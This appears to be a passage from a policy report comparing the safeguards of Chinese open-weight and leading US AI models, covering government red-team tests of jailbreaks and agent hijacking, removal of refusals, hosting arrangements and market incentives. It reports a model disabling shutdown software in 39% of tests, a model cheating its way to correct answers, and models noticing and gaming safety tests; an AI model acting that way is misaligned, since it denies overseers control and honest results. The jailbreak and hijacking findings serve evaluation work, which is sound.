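| Protection | On the developer's own service | On a copy that another company runs abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese filing and safety assessment | required for public chatbots in China | no legal force |
| Z.ai's filter and monitor for hacking requests to GLM-5.3 | active | absent unless the host builds its own |
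| Refusals trained into the model | present | present until someone removes them |
| Gaps left in the training data, as in Hy4 | present | present, and hard to fill |
| Published test results | valid | valid only for an unmodified copy |

The index's panel thought that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own initiative. If so, even their low grades may overstate the protection a customer abroad receives, since part of the credit is for rules that don't apply outside China. Some effects of the rules do reach customers abroad, because a developer that trains a model to pass a content assessment in China usually exports the same weights, including the model's political refusals. Those refusals do little to stop someone who wants help with a cyberattack.

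Chinese regulators are moving closer to addressing the dangers that the frameworks cover. Authorities began building a national safety benchmark for models in July 2026, though Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it addresses problems such as data leaks and false statements. A government policy document in September added loss of control to its list of risks, and officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI. As of mid-2025, China had no close equivalent of the American and British testing bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the country's AI safety institute existed mainly to represent it abroad and did not seem set up to test advanced models itself. None of the plans so far clearly covers model weights that a company has already published.

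American export controls may also play a part. Some people who met with Asia Society's delegation argued that the controls leave Chinese labs with less computing power for testing. They have an interest in making this argument, and writing a safety framework takes hardly any computing power. The argument is more plausible for tests that need a lot of it, such as long trials of what a model can do as an agent.

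### Weakened pledges at the leading labs

Price competition makes AI use less safe only if the leading labs do more on safety than the developers who gain users from it. They do, but the gap is smaller than the leading labs' earlier promises implied. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if a model came close to certain danger thresholds.

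Anthropic once committed to pausing on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it commits only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors are doing. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, and its leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. In comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the index, Russell said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That goes further than the frameworks, which permit exceptions but don't state that a company will use them.

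The leaders' testing has gaps too. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. Such a trial is a controlled experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Almost none had a truly independent party review its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time. Tests that finish that late can't prevent harm a dangerous model might already have done inside the company, such as tampering with its systems.

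This nearly removes the difference between Anthropic and cheaper developers on pausing, because a conditional promise to consider a pause is worth little more than no promise. A customer who stays with Anthropic for its pause commitment gets less than before. The difference in testing and disclosure remains large. Anthropic and OpenAI publish enough for a panel to notice when they weaken their commitments, while DeepSeek has published no framework. The December and July grades show no sign of this gap closing, though they predate Tencent's system card and the other steps of the autumn. A fair comparison at the end of 2026 would probably show a smaller difference between Anthropic and Tencent than between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

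The new wording also ties the leading labs' standards to those of their competitors. One panel member objected that under the frameworks "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". A cheaper developer that releases a highly capable model with few safeguards could therefore give OpenAI or Anthropic grounds to relax their own safeguards, even if they lose no customers to that developer.

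## How cheaper models behave in government safety tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also made the 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's costs, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests of Chinese models and publish the results. In these tests, Chinese models usually refuse requests less often than the leading American ones, though the gap depends on the model, the kind of request and which safeguards the testers left on.

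### Capability, refusal and hijacking

Both bodies measure capability because refusals matter most in models that could otherwise do the dangerous thing. Much of what they publish on Chinese models concerns hacking. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of models on chemistry and biology and studies of how persuasive they are, but UK AISI's public comparison of open-weight and closed models covers only cybersecurity.

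Refusal tests measure how often a model complies with a request it should refuse. CAISI also tries jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It then checks how much relevant detail the answer contains, since a model can comply with a jailbreak and still write nothing useful.

The hijacking tests check whether an agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in what it reads, such as an email telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. CAISI runs them in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documents. These tests should matter more than the refusal tests to a company like Lindy, whose assistant reads other people's emails all day, because few of its users will ask for help with hacking.

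To compare models over time, CAISI combines the capability results into one rating per model, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model *i* has an ability $\theta_i$, each task *j* has a difficulty $\delta_j$, and the probability that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, using a scale where 400 more points of ability means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and solves 91% of them. When CAISI says a Chinese model is some months behind, it means that an American model released that much earlier had about the same rating.

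### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished testing it three weeks later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the scores below, out of 100. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic gave only to selected security organisations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
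| ExploitBench | building an attack on a known software flaw | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level overall with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but its results varied by subject. It kept up on science questions and fell well behind on software and hacking. Its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

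Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. PortBench is private, so its questions can't have leaked into a model's training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* makes a more alarming claim that seems to contradict the table. Both could be right, because ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and scores what it builds from that flaw, while finding the flaw is a separate skill.

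Refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 thirty requests for help with cyberattacks, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks with no stated criminal purpose, allowing up to 300 messages on each, and it never refused. Its safeguards seem to react to stated bad intentions rather than to dangerous work. This is a hard problem for any developer, because security engineers also build exploits to show that a flaw needs fixing, and a model that refused all such work would be useless to them.

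GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so an answer that counted against the model may have been factually wrong.

GLM-5.2 did best on hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, with four goals and three delivery methods, and none succeeded. CAISI then ran a program that searches for new attacks suited to each model. The program took longer to hijack GLM-5.2 than the other open-weight models, but less time than the closed American ones. This result comes from only one goal and one delivery method, and CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

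As of June, GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or refusals.

### Which safeguards were switched on

For these tests, CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, with no filters around them. It used the American models through cloud services. In the refusal and hijacking tests, it ran them with the system-level safeguards that any customer gets. In the capability tests, it ran them without those safeguards to see the most they could do.

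The refusal tests therefore compare an open-weight model on its own with a closed model plus its developer's safeguards. That comparison is fair for a company deciding between running GLM-5.2 itself and renting Opus, but it is a poor test of whether Z.ai trains refusals less well than Anthropic, because Opus also had classifiers to block what its training let through. Testing an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss, also without added safeguards, would have helped separate the effect of training from that of the safeguards, but all the American models CAISI used for the refusal tests were closed.

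A business that rents GLM-5.2 from a host with good filters gets more protection than CAISI measured. CAISI warns that results might differ on Z.ai's own service or another host's. Z.ai appears to serve a compressed copy of the model, so CAISI used the same compression and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for errors.

CAISI also left every model's trained refusals in place and tried to get past them with prompts alone. For an open-weight model, this gives only a lower bound on how easy misuse is, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing them from Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at a few thousand dollars of computing. GLM-5.2's good record on openly malicious requests therefore shows how it responds to casual users, but its refusals would hardly slow down a criminal group that employs an engineer.

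### Earlier results on DeepSeek and Kimi

GLM-5.2 looks much better when compared with Chinese models from a year earlier. In September 2025, NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published results for three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on that model were 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow planted instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

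CAISI next tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, publishing capability and censorship scores but no refusal or hijacking results. The model solved 40% of one set of hacking challenges, the same share as DeepSeek V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

The 94% compliance rate and GLM-5.2's low rate come from different developers, and possibly from different sets of requests, so the drop may not reflect progress by Chinese developers in general. GLM-5.2 also answered fewer dangerous biology questions than the other Chinese models CAISI tested alongside it, so at least some of the improvement is specific to Z.ai.

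There is better evidence that the gap in hacking ability is closing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of the best open-weight models at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer range is wide partly because two kinds of test produced different results. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack against a company network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

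UK AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than their scores indicate. Safeguards barely interfered with its testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, but the refusals did not persist.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, all on hacking, so the assessment does not cover biology or hijacking.

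| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2's score in that article is three points higher than in CAISI's own report, so scores from the two should not be mixed.

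Kimi K3 was better at hacking than the other Chinese model but far behind the American ones. It completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gives it initial access. A real network would be harder to attack, because the simulated one has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

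Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or carry out attacks. The institutes give no refusal rate or comparison with American models on this point, so the evidence is more limited than for GLM-5.2.

The Decoder suggests why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than in general ability. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a model that learned mostly from Claude's answers would have seen few examples of that skill. If this is right, the safeguards on a closed model also limited what a cheaper competitor could learn from it. This is a guess, and Moonshot may simply have put little effort into training the model to hack.

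### When a weaker model without refusals is the safer one

Consider someone who can only type requests, and take a model's usefulness for an attack as its capability times the share of attempts that its safeguards let through. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 on ExploitBench and let everything through. Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 with its filters off, so those filters have to stop more than 44% of attempts before Opus becomes the less useful of the two:

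$$1 - \frac{21.4}{38.1} \approx 0.44$$

The figure for Mythos Preview is 63%. Closed models seem to do much better than that. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was more useful to an attacker, though less capable.

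The result reverses for the most severe kind of exploit, which gives an attacker full control of the target. With their filters off, the leading American models achieved this on 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. However careless Moonshot was about refusals, Kimi K3 couldn't produce these exploits, so the American models are more dangerous here if their filters let through even one attempt in a hundred.

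Both calculations leave out repeated attempts, which favour the cheaper models. If Kimi K3 finishes the simulated network attack one time in ten, ten runs give about a 65% chance of at least one success. UK AISI estimated that one full-length run on that network costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro doesn't get as far, but an attacker can run it 71 times for the price of one Opus run, and nobody would notice the repeated attempts on a private copy.

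### GLM-5.3 and the results since August

In mid-2026, the open-weight models with weak refusals were also poor at the most dangerous kinds of attack, which provided some protection. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in stages from August, removed much of that protection within weeks.

On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test results on 30 October and found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

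The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 that month. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an openly available model, though it trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions. Some of its correct answers came from cheating, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Such behavior also matters to ordinary customers, because a company that gives an agent access to its files relies on the agent to stay within its instructions.

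The most detailed figures on GLM-5.3's safeguards come from a competitor, Anthropic. Its post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic gains when customers distrust Z.ai, and it chose both the techniques and the tests. But Z.ai has published the model's weights, so anyone can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3.

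If the Anthropic figures are roughly right, GLM-5.3's safeguards stop at most about a third of such attempts. Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. They also note that the same abilities help defenders.

### An evaluator with a side

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government wants American AI to beat Chinese AI. When CAISI published its DeepSeek results in 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST. The government's AI plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. It gives no such instruction for xAI or Mistral, although both failed the AI Safety Index. A customer comparing DeepSeek with Grok may therefore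 know more about DeepSeek's faults only because CAISI looked for them.

National interest also affects what counts as a fault. CAISI measures how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, which concerns political influence rather than misuse. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese-language tests and 7% in English ones.

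CAISI's independence from the White House is also in doubt. A letter about the agency (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article headlined "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow".

All this is a good reason to distrust the emphasis of the reports, but it doesn't show that the measurements are wrong. CAISI has published results favorable to Chinese AI, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking and its refusals of openly malicious requests, and called that model's safeguards and security "mixed". Others have been less careful. An August article from the think tank CNAS (2026) calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak" and urges the United States to go on the offensive against China's AI developers. Anyone who relies on such summaries will miss the favorable results.

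UK AISI's finding that safeguards barely impeded its tests is useful support for CAISI's results, though Britain is an American ally. SaferAI, a nonprofit, found no refusals from GLM-5.2. This is consistent with CAISI's result on exploit tasks with no stated malicious purpose, although CAISI saw the model refuse most openly malicious requests. Outsiders can rerun the public benchmarks on the published weights, but CAISI's own sets of hijacking, biology and malicious cyber requests are private, so the safety figures are harder to check than the capability figures.

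Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, also found faults when it tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in October 2026 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. Government testers had concentrated on V4 Pro, which has far less traffic than Flash.

According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Flash behaved better than earlier V4 models in several of the 34 evaluations, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned of an upcoming shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when its instructions explicitly required it to allow the shutdown. Companies that know to include such an instruction can apparently avoid most of this behaviour.

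Fangcun cautions that the model often seemed to recognise it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) described how Chinese models went within a few months from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American ones. If models behave better when they notice, the refusal and shutdown results make both countries' models look safer than they are.

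## Who is responsible for safeguards when another company hosts the model

CAISI tested the Chinese models without filters. Most business customers use these models through a host, which could filter requests, keep records and close accounts. Hosts differ in how much of this they do, and their contracts leave most of this work to the customer.

Suppose someone asks an email assistant like Lindy's to write a message that poses as a bank and requests the reader's password. The assistant runs on an open-weight DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's refusal training is built into the weights, so it may block the request wherever the model runs. The table shows who can act if it doesn't.

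| | DeepSeek's own service | Large cloud platform | Specialist host | Company's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters requests | no promise in the terms | Microsoft by default, Amazon if the customer sets it up | no promise in the terms | the company |
| Checks accounts | DeepSeek, at registration | the cloud company | the host, mainly for payment | the company |
| Keeps logs | DeepSeek, for suspected violations | little by default for open models | depends on the host and the settings | the company |
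| Can cut off the customer | DeepSeek | the cloud company | the host | nobody |
| Can fix a fault | DeepSeek | the cloud company, with filters or newer weights | the host, with newer weights | the company, if it has the skills |

On all four routes, only the assistant's maker knows who typed each request. A host sees one business account that carries requests from thousands of people, so it would struggle to link two suspicious questions to the same person. Closing the account would also cut off everyone else who uses the assistant.

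### The developer's own service

In its terms of service, DeepSeek (2025) calls its product a neutral, basic technology and makes customers responsible for whatever they build on it. Customers must manage their users, monitor for misuse and prepare for emergencies. DeepSeek can restrict or close an account without notice, keep records of suspected crimes and report them to the authorities. Chinese law governs the contract.

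DeepSeek can also replace a faulty model on its own servers immediately, but other hosts keep running the old copy until they install the new one.

### Large cloud platforms

Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* divides the models on its cloud into those it sells directly, which it has evaluated, and all others, which "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Microsoft advises customers to run their own tests on models in both groups. The unevaluated group includes open models from Hugging Face and from Fireworks, a specialist host that operates inside Microsoft's cloud. It also includes Anthropic's Claude, so the label indicates whether Microsoft has evaluated a model, not how safe the model is.

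Chinese models appear in both groups. Kimi K3 reaches Microsoft's customers through Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), so Microsoft has not evaluated it. But Microsoft sells two older Kimi models directly, as its *Kimi-K2.6* and *Kimi-K2.7-Code* pages show. A customer who upgrades from K2.6 to K3 therefore loses Microsoft's evaluation. On the K2.6 page, Microsoft warns of an elevated risk that the model will reproduce protected material, such as song lyrics, but under safety test results it notes only that the provider supplied no information.

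Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article that favours restrictions on Chinese models, reports that Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have tested any specific Chinese model. It also suggests that Microsoft's group of unevaluated models includes Chinese open-weight models in general, but the two Kimi pages contradict this.

Microsoft puts filters for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content on language models that it serves by the token, but customers can switch the filters off. Customers who rent dedicated machines, and some who call the model through a different programming interface, have to add filtering themselves. None of the four categories obviously covers a phishing email or a request to break into a network.

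AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced the arrival of models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba on Amazon's AI platform. Amazon may use automated tools to look for abuse and can suspend customers who break its rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for its European cloud, lists the models whose text Amazon stores for this purpose:

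- It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some eligible customers.
- It keeps traffic to OpenAI's closed models for up to 30 days if a classifier flags it.
- It exempts OpenAI's gpt-oss by name, and lists no Chinese model.

Google's practice is similar. It logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days for models it designates "Advanced AI", according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. All of these models come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google also hosts open models, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to *Use open models*. Google Cloud's *Security controls* page states that prompt logging for open models is off by default.

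At both companies, the heavier monitoring covers closed models and leaves out open-weight ones, including American ones. Capability is only part of the reason. Fable and GPT Astra can do more damage than GLM-5.2, but Google's list also includes OpenAI's cheap Luna models. Another reason is that the developer of a closed model can set conditions. To use Fable 5, Google's customers must agree to share their data from the model with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, also tells its customers that Fable comes with a mandatory 30-day retention period for safety reviews. A developer that publishes its weights under a permissive licence can't require this of the companies that host them.

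Amazon sells a set of filters called Guardrails, which customers can use with any model. AWS's *Security, privacy, responsible AI* page advertises that they block up to 88% of harmful content, but that figure is for toxic text and images and may not apply to hacking requests. Amazon did not require Guardrails when it began to offer DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, though it "strongly" recommended adding them, according to Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails* (2025).

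### Specialist hosts

DeepInfra, a Californian host, deletes most customer text as soon as it has answered the request, but its terms make an exception for records it needs to investigate abuse (DeepInfra, 2026). It bans illegal use and malware, and can suspend a customer who creates a security or legal risk. It provides open-source models "as is", accepts no responsibility for their quality or reliability, and requires customers to cover its losses if someone sues over their use.

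DeepInfra stores so little text that it would struggle to notice misuse that unfolds over weeks. Closed models are again an exception. According to DeepInfra's *Data privacy* page, when a customer uses a Google model through DeepInfra, Google logs the prompts for a limited time to look for violations.

Together AI, a competitor, reserves the right to monitor use and can suspend access to prevent a credible risk of harm. Customers can choose to have none of their text stored, and they are responsible for everything they send and everything the model generates in response. The terms set a minimum age of 13 and require accurate billing details, but they don't require customers to describe what they plan to build.

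Neither company's terms promise a content filter. Either may run one anyway, but a customer couldn't hold the company to it.

### The customer's own servers

If the company that makes the assistant runs the model itself, it is responsible for every safeguard beyond the refusals trained into the model. Nobody outside the company sees phishing requests or can cut off its access to the model. When DeepSeek publishes an improved model, the company has to notice, test and install it.

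This route is hard to take with the largest models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts expect few users to run it themselves because of the computing cost, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants*. Smaller open-weight models are much easier to run.

### What Moonshot requires of hosts

A developer can attach conditions to published weights through their licence. The one on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* download page is stricter than most, but its conditions are commercial:

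- A company that sells access to models, and whose total revenue (including affiliates) exceeds $20 million over any 12 months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".
- Companies that only pass requests on, as routers do, don't need the agreement. Neither do companies that build the model into a finished product.
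- Internal use is exempt from both requirements, as is use through Moonshot or its certified partners.

The licence also requires users to obey the law, but it doesn't oblige a host to filter requests, check customers or report misuse.

Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Still, OpenRouter listed seven companies selling K3 on the day of its release (Willison, 2026).

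The separate agreements could contain safety conditions, since Moonshot could refuse a host that has no filters, but their terms are mostly private. Databricks passes some terms on to customers who use Kimi models, including bans on building competing products with them and on removing Moonshot's notices, both of which protect Moonshot's business. In late August, Moonshot's talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google had not settled revenue shares, access to data or how to audit token counts, according to a Reuters report that Fortune summarised.

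### One name, many services

The safeguards around a model are only one of the things that change with the host. Li and colleagues, who measured hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025, argue that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is buying. They define the service by eight things:

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

These are the model version, the host, the programming interface, the longest text it accepts, the price, the speed, the reliability and the date. Reliability varied widely, with some hosts slow to respond to fewer than 0.3% of requests and others to nearly 5%. Speeds also changed in the weeks after a model's launch, so a test from October might not describe the service in December.

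Some hosts reported failures in ways that software can't interpret, such as an empty answer marked as a success. If a filter blocked a request on such a host, the customer might not be able to tell whether the filter or a technical fault caused the failure.

Li and colleagues did not measure safety. They list added safety layers, hidden changes to prompts, further training and compression as ways hosts' versions of a model might differ, but did not test for any of them. They also did not verify that hosts were running the weights they advertised. Several of them disclose that they work for AI Ping, the routing service that collected the data, which benefits if customers believe that hosts vary.

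Researchers have yet to send the same harmful requests to every host of one model and compare how often each host complies. Until they do, nobody can check CAISI's warning that its results may not hold on other hosts.

### Products built on another developer's weights

A host at least sells the model under its original name, while a derivative model often gets a new one. Harvey Tenet, the legal model that Harvey built on Kimi K3, is one example whose origin is public.

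Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the training is harmless, but if Harvey included examples of refusals, Tenet could be more careful than Kimi K3. Harvey announced results only for legal tasks, so they don't show whether Tenet is more or less careful. For a law firm, the more realistic danger is probably an instruction hidden in a document from the other side. Government testers did not try that kind of attack on Kimi K3, so Harvey had no published government result to start from.

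A customer can learn where Tenet came from because Harvey announced it. Kimi K3's licence requires a product to show the name "Kimi K3" on screen only if the product passes the revenue or user threshold. Below that, a client whose contract is processed with Tenet may never hear of Moonshot. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen into a system called Snowdon, then built Thomson-1 on Snowdon. Neither name shows the link to Alibaba, which can matter legally where a ban on Chinese models extends to their derivatives.

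Developers can also build on a model without using its weights. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). A rule that requires companies to disclose whose weights they started from would not cover this.

Hosts also run modified models they know little about. Microsoft lets customers upload their own fine-tuned versions of open models and run them through Fireworks. Even a thorough evaluation of the original model would not cover these versions.

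### The case for hosting it oneself

Published weights give a careful customer some protection that a closed model can't. Just Security's article, though hostile to Chinese models, accepts that companies can inspect them and run them on American hardware, so that no data reaches China and nobody in Beijing can tamper with the service. Customers who send data to Moonshot AI's own service have to trust the company's promise, on its *Data Processing and Security* page, not to train on that data.

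The same arrangement keeps data from American companies. A hospital that uses Fable must let someone store its prompts for up to 30 days. If it runs an open-weight model itself, it decides what to keep. This privacy is as valuable to a fraudster as it is to the hospital, because developers and hosts use stored prompts to discover misuse.

A company with its own copy of a model can test it as much as it likes, and the results stay valid because the copy doesn't change. Testing can expose hidden faults that nobody could find by reading the weights, which are billions of numbers. According to Just Security, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects politically sensitive in China. A company that knows this can scan the code before using it.

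A host can add protection too. On Microsoft's cloud, Kimi K2.6 comes with filters, and an email company could add its own check for messages that pretend to come from a bank. But Microsoft can bill for its filters separately, which gives a customer who chose the model for its low price a reason to switch them off.

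## Whether buyers pay for safety

Buyers are more likely to pay for safety if it protects them and they can tell they are getting it. A company that switches off the filters on a cheap model saves money and may lose nothing, because the filters mostly protect other people.

### Whom the safeguards protect

| Quality | Who mainly benefits | Can the buyer check it before paying? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cover | the buyer | yes, in the contract |
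| Reliability | the buyer | partly, by trying the model |
| Data security | the buyer and its customers | hardly, except through audits |
| Resistance to hijacking | the buyer and its customers | partly, since testers cover some models |
| Refusing to help an attacker | strangers | yes, but it has little reason to |
| Limits on dangerous capability | strangers | hardly |

Lindy has a good reason to pay for a model that resists hijacking, because if someone hijacks its email assistant and steals a user's passwords, the user will leave and may sue. But if someone uses the assistant to write phishing emails, the victims lose money and will probably never learn which software wrote the message.

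Economists call such a loss an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. A factory that doesn't pay for the damage it does to a river will pollute more than one that does. Similarly, the buyer of an AI model gets almost none of the benefit when the model refuses to help a criminal, so it will pay little for refusals even if it knows how well they work. Lawsuits and bad publicity shift some of the loss to the buyer. For example, a bank would be embarrassed if its chatbot explained how to commit fraud.

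A developer may also invest too little in safety that its customers do value. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The model lowers each company's costs but also causes accidents. The cost per unit of output is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}}$$

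where $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, $b$ measures how expensive accidents are, $n$ is the amount of safety training data and $\beta$ is how quickly more data helps. If $\beta$ is 0.5, four times as much data halves the cost of accidents.

The developer decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each company over the fee. A safer model is worth more, so the fee goes up, but the developer gets only part of the gain. Suppose $1 million of safety work raises everyone's combined profit by $1.5 million before the cost of the work. If the developer gets half of that gain, it would lose $250,000 by doing the work, so it doesn't do it. The companies that buy access, by contrast, spend more on their own extra safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a company with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals.

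Tsoy finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but that a strict one lowers profits and might drive the developer out of the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. Its main version has only one developer, so it can't show what happens when a cheaper competitor with weaker safeguards appears.

### Qualities that buyers cannot see

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose that used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer. Every car should then be sold. But buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars sell at the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth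 $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $1,000 for it. If the price drops to $500, owners who value their cars at more than $500 won't sell either, and the average car on offer is worth only $375 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

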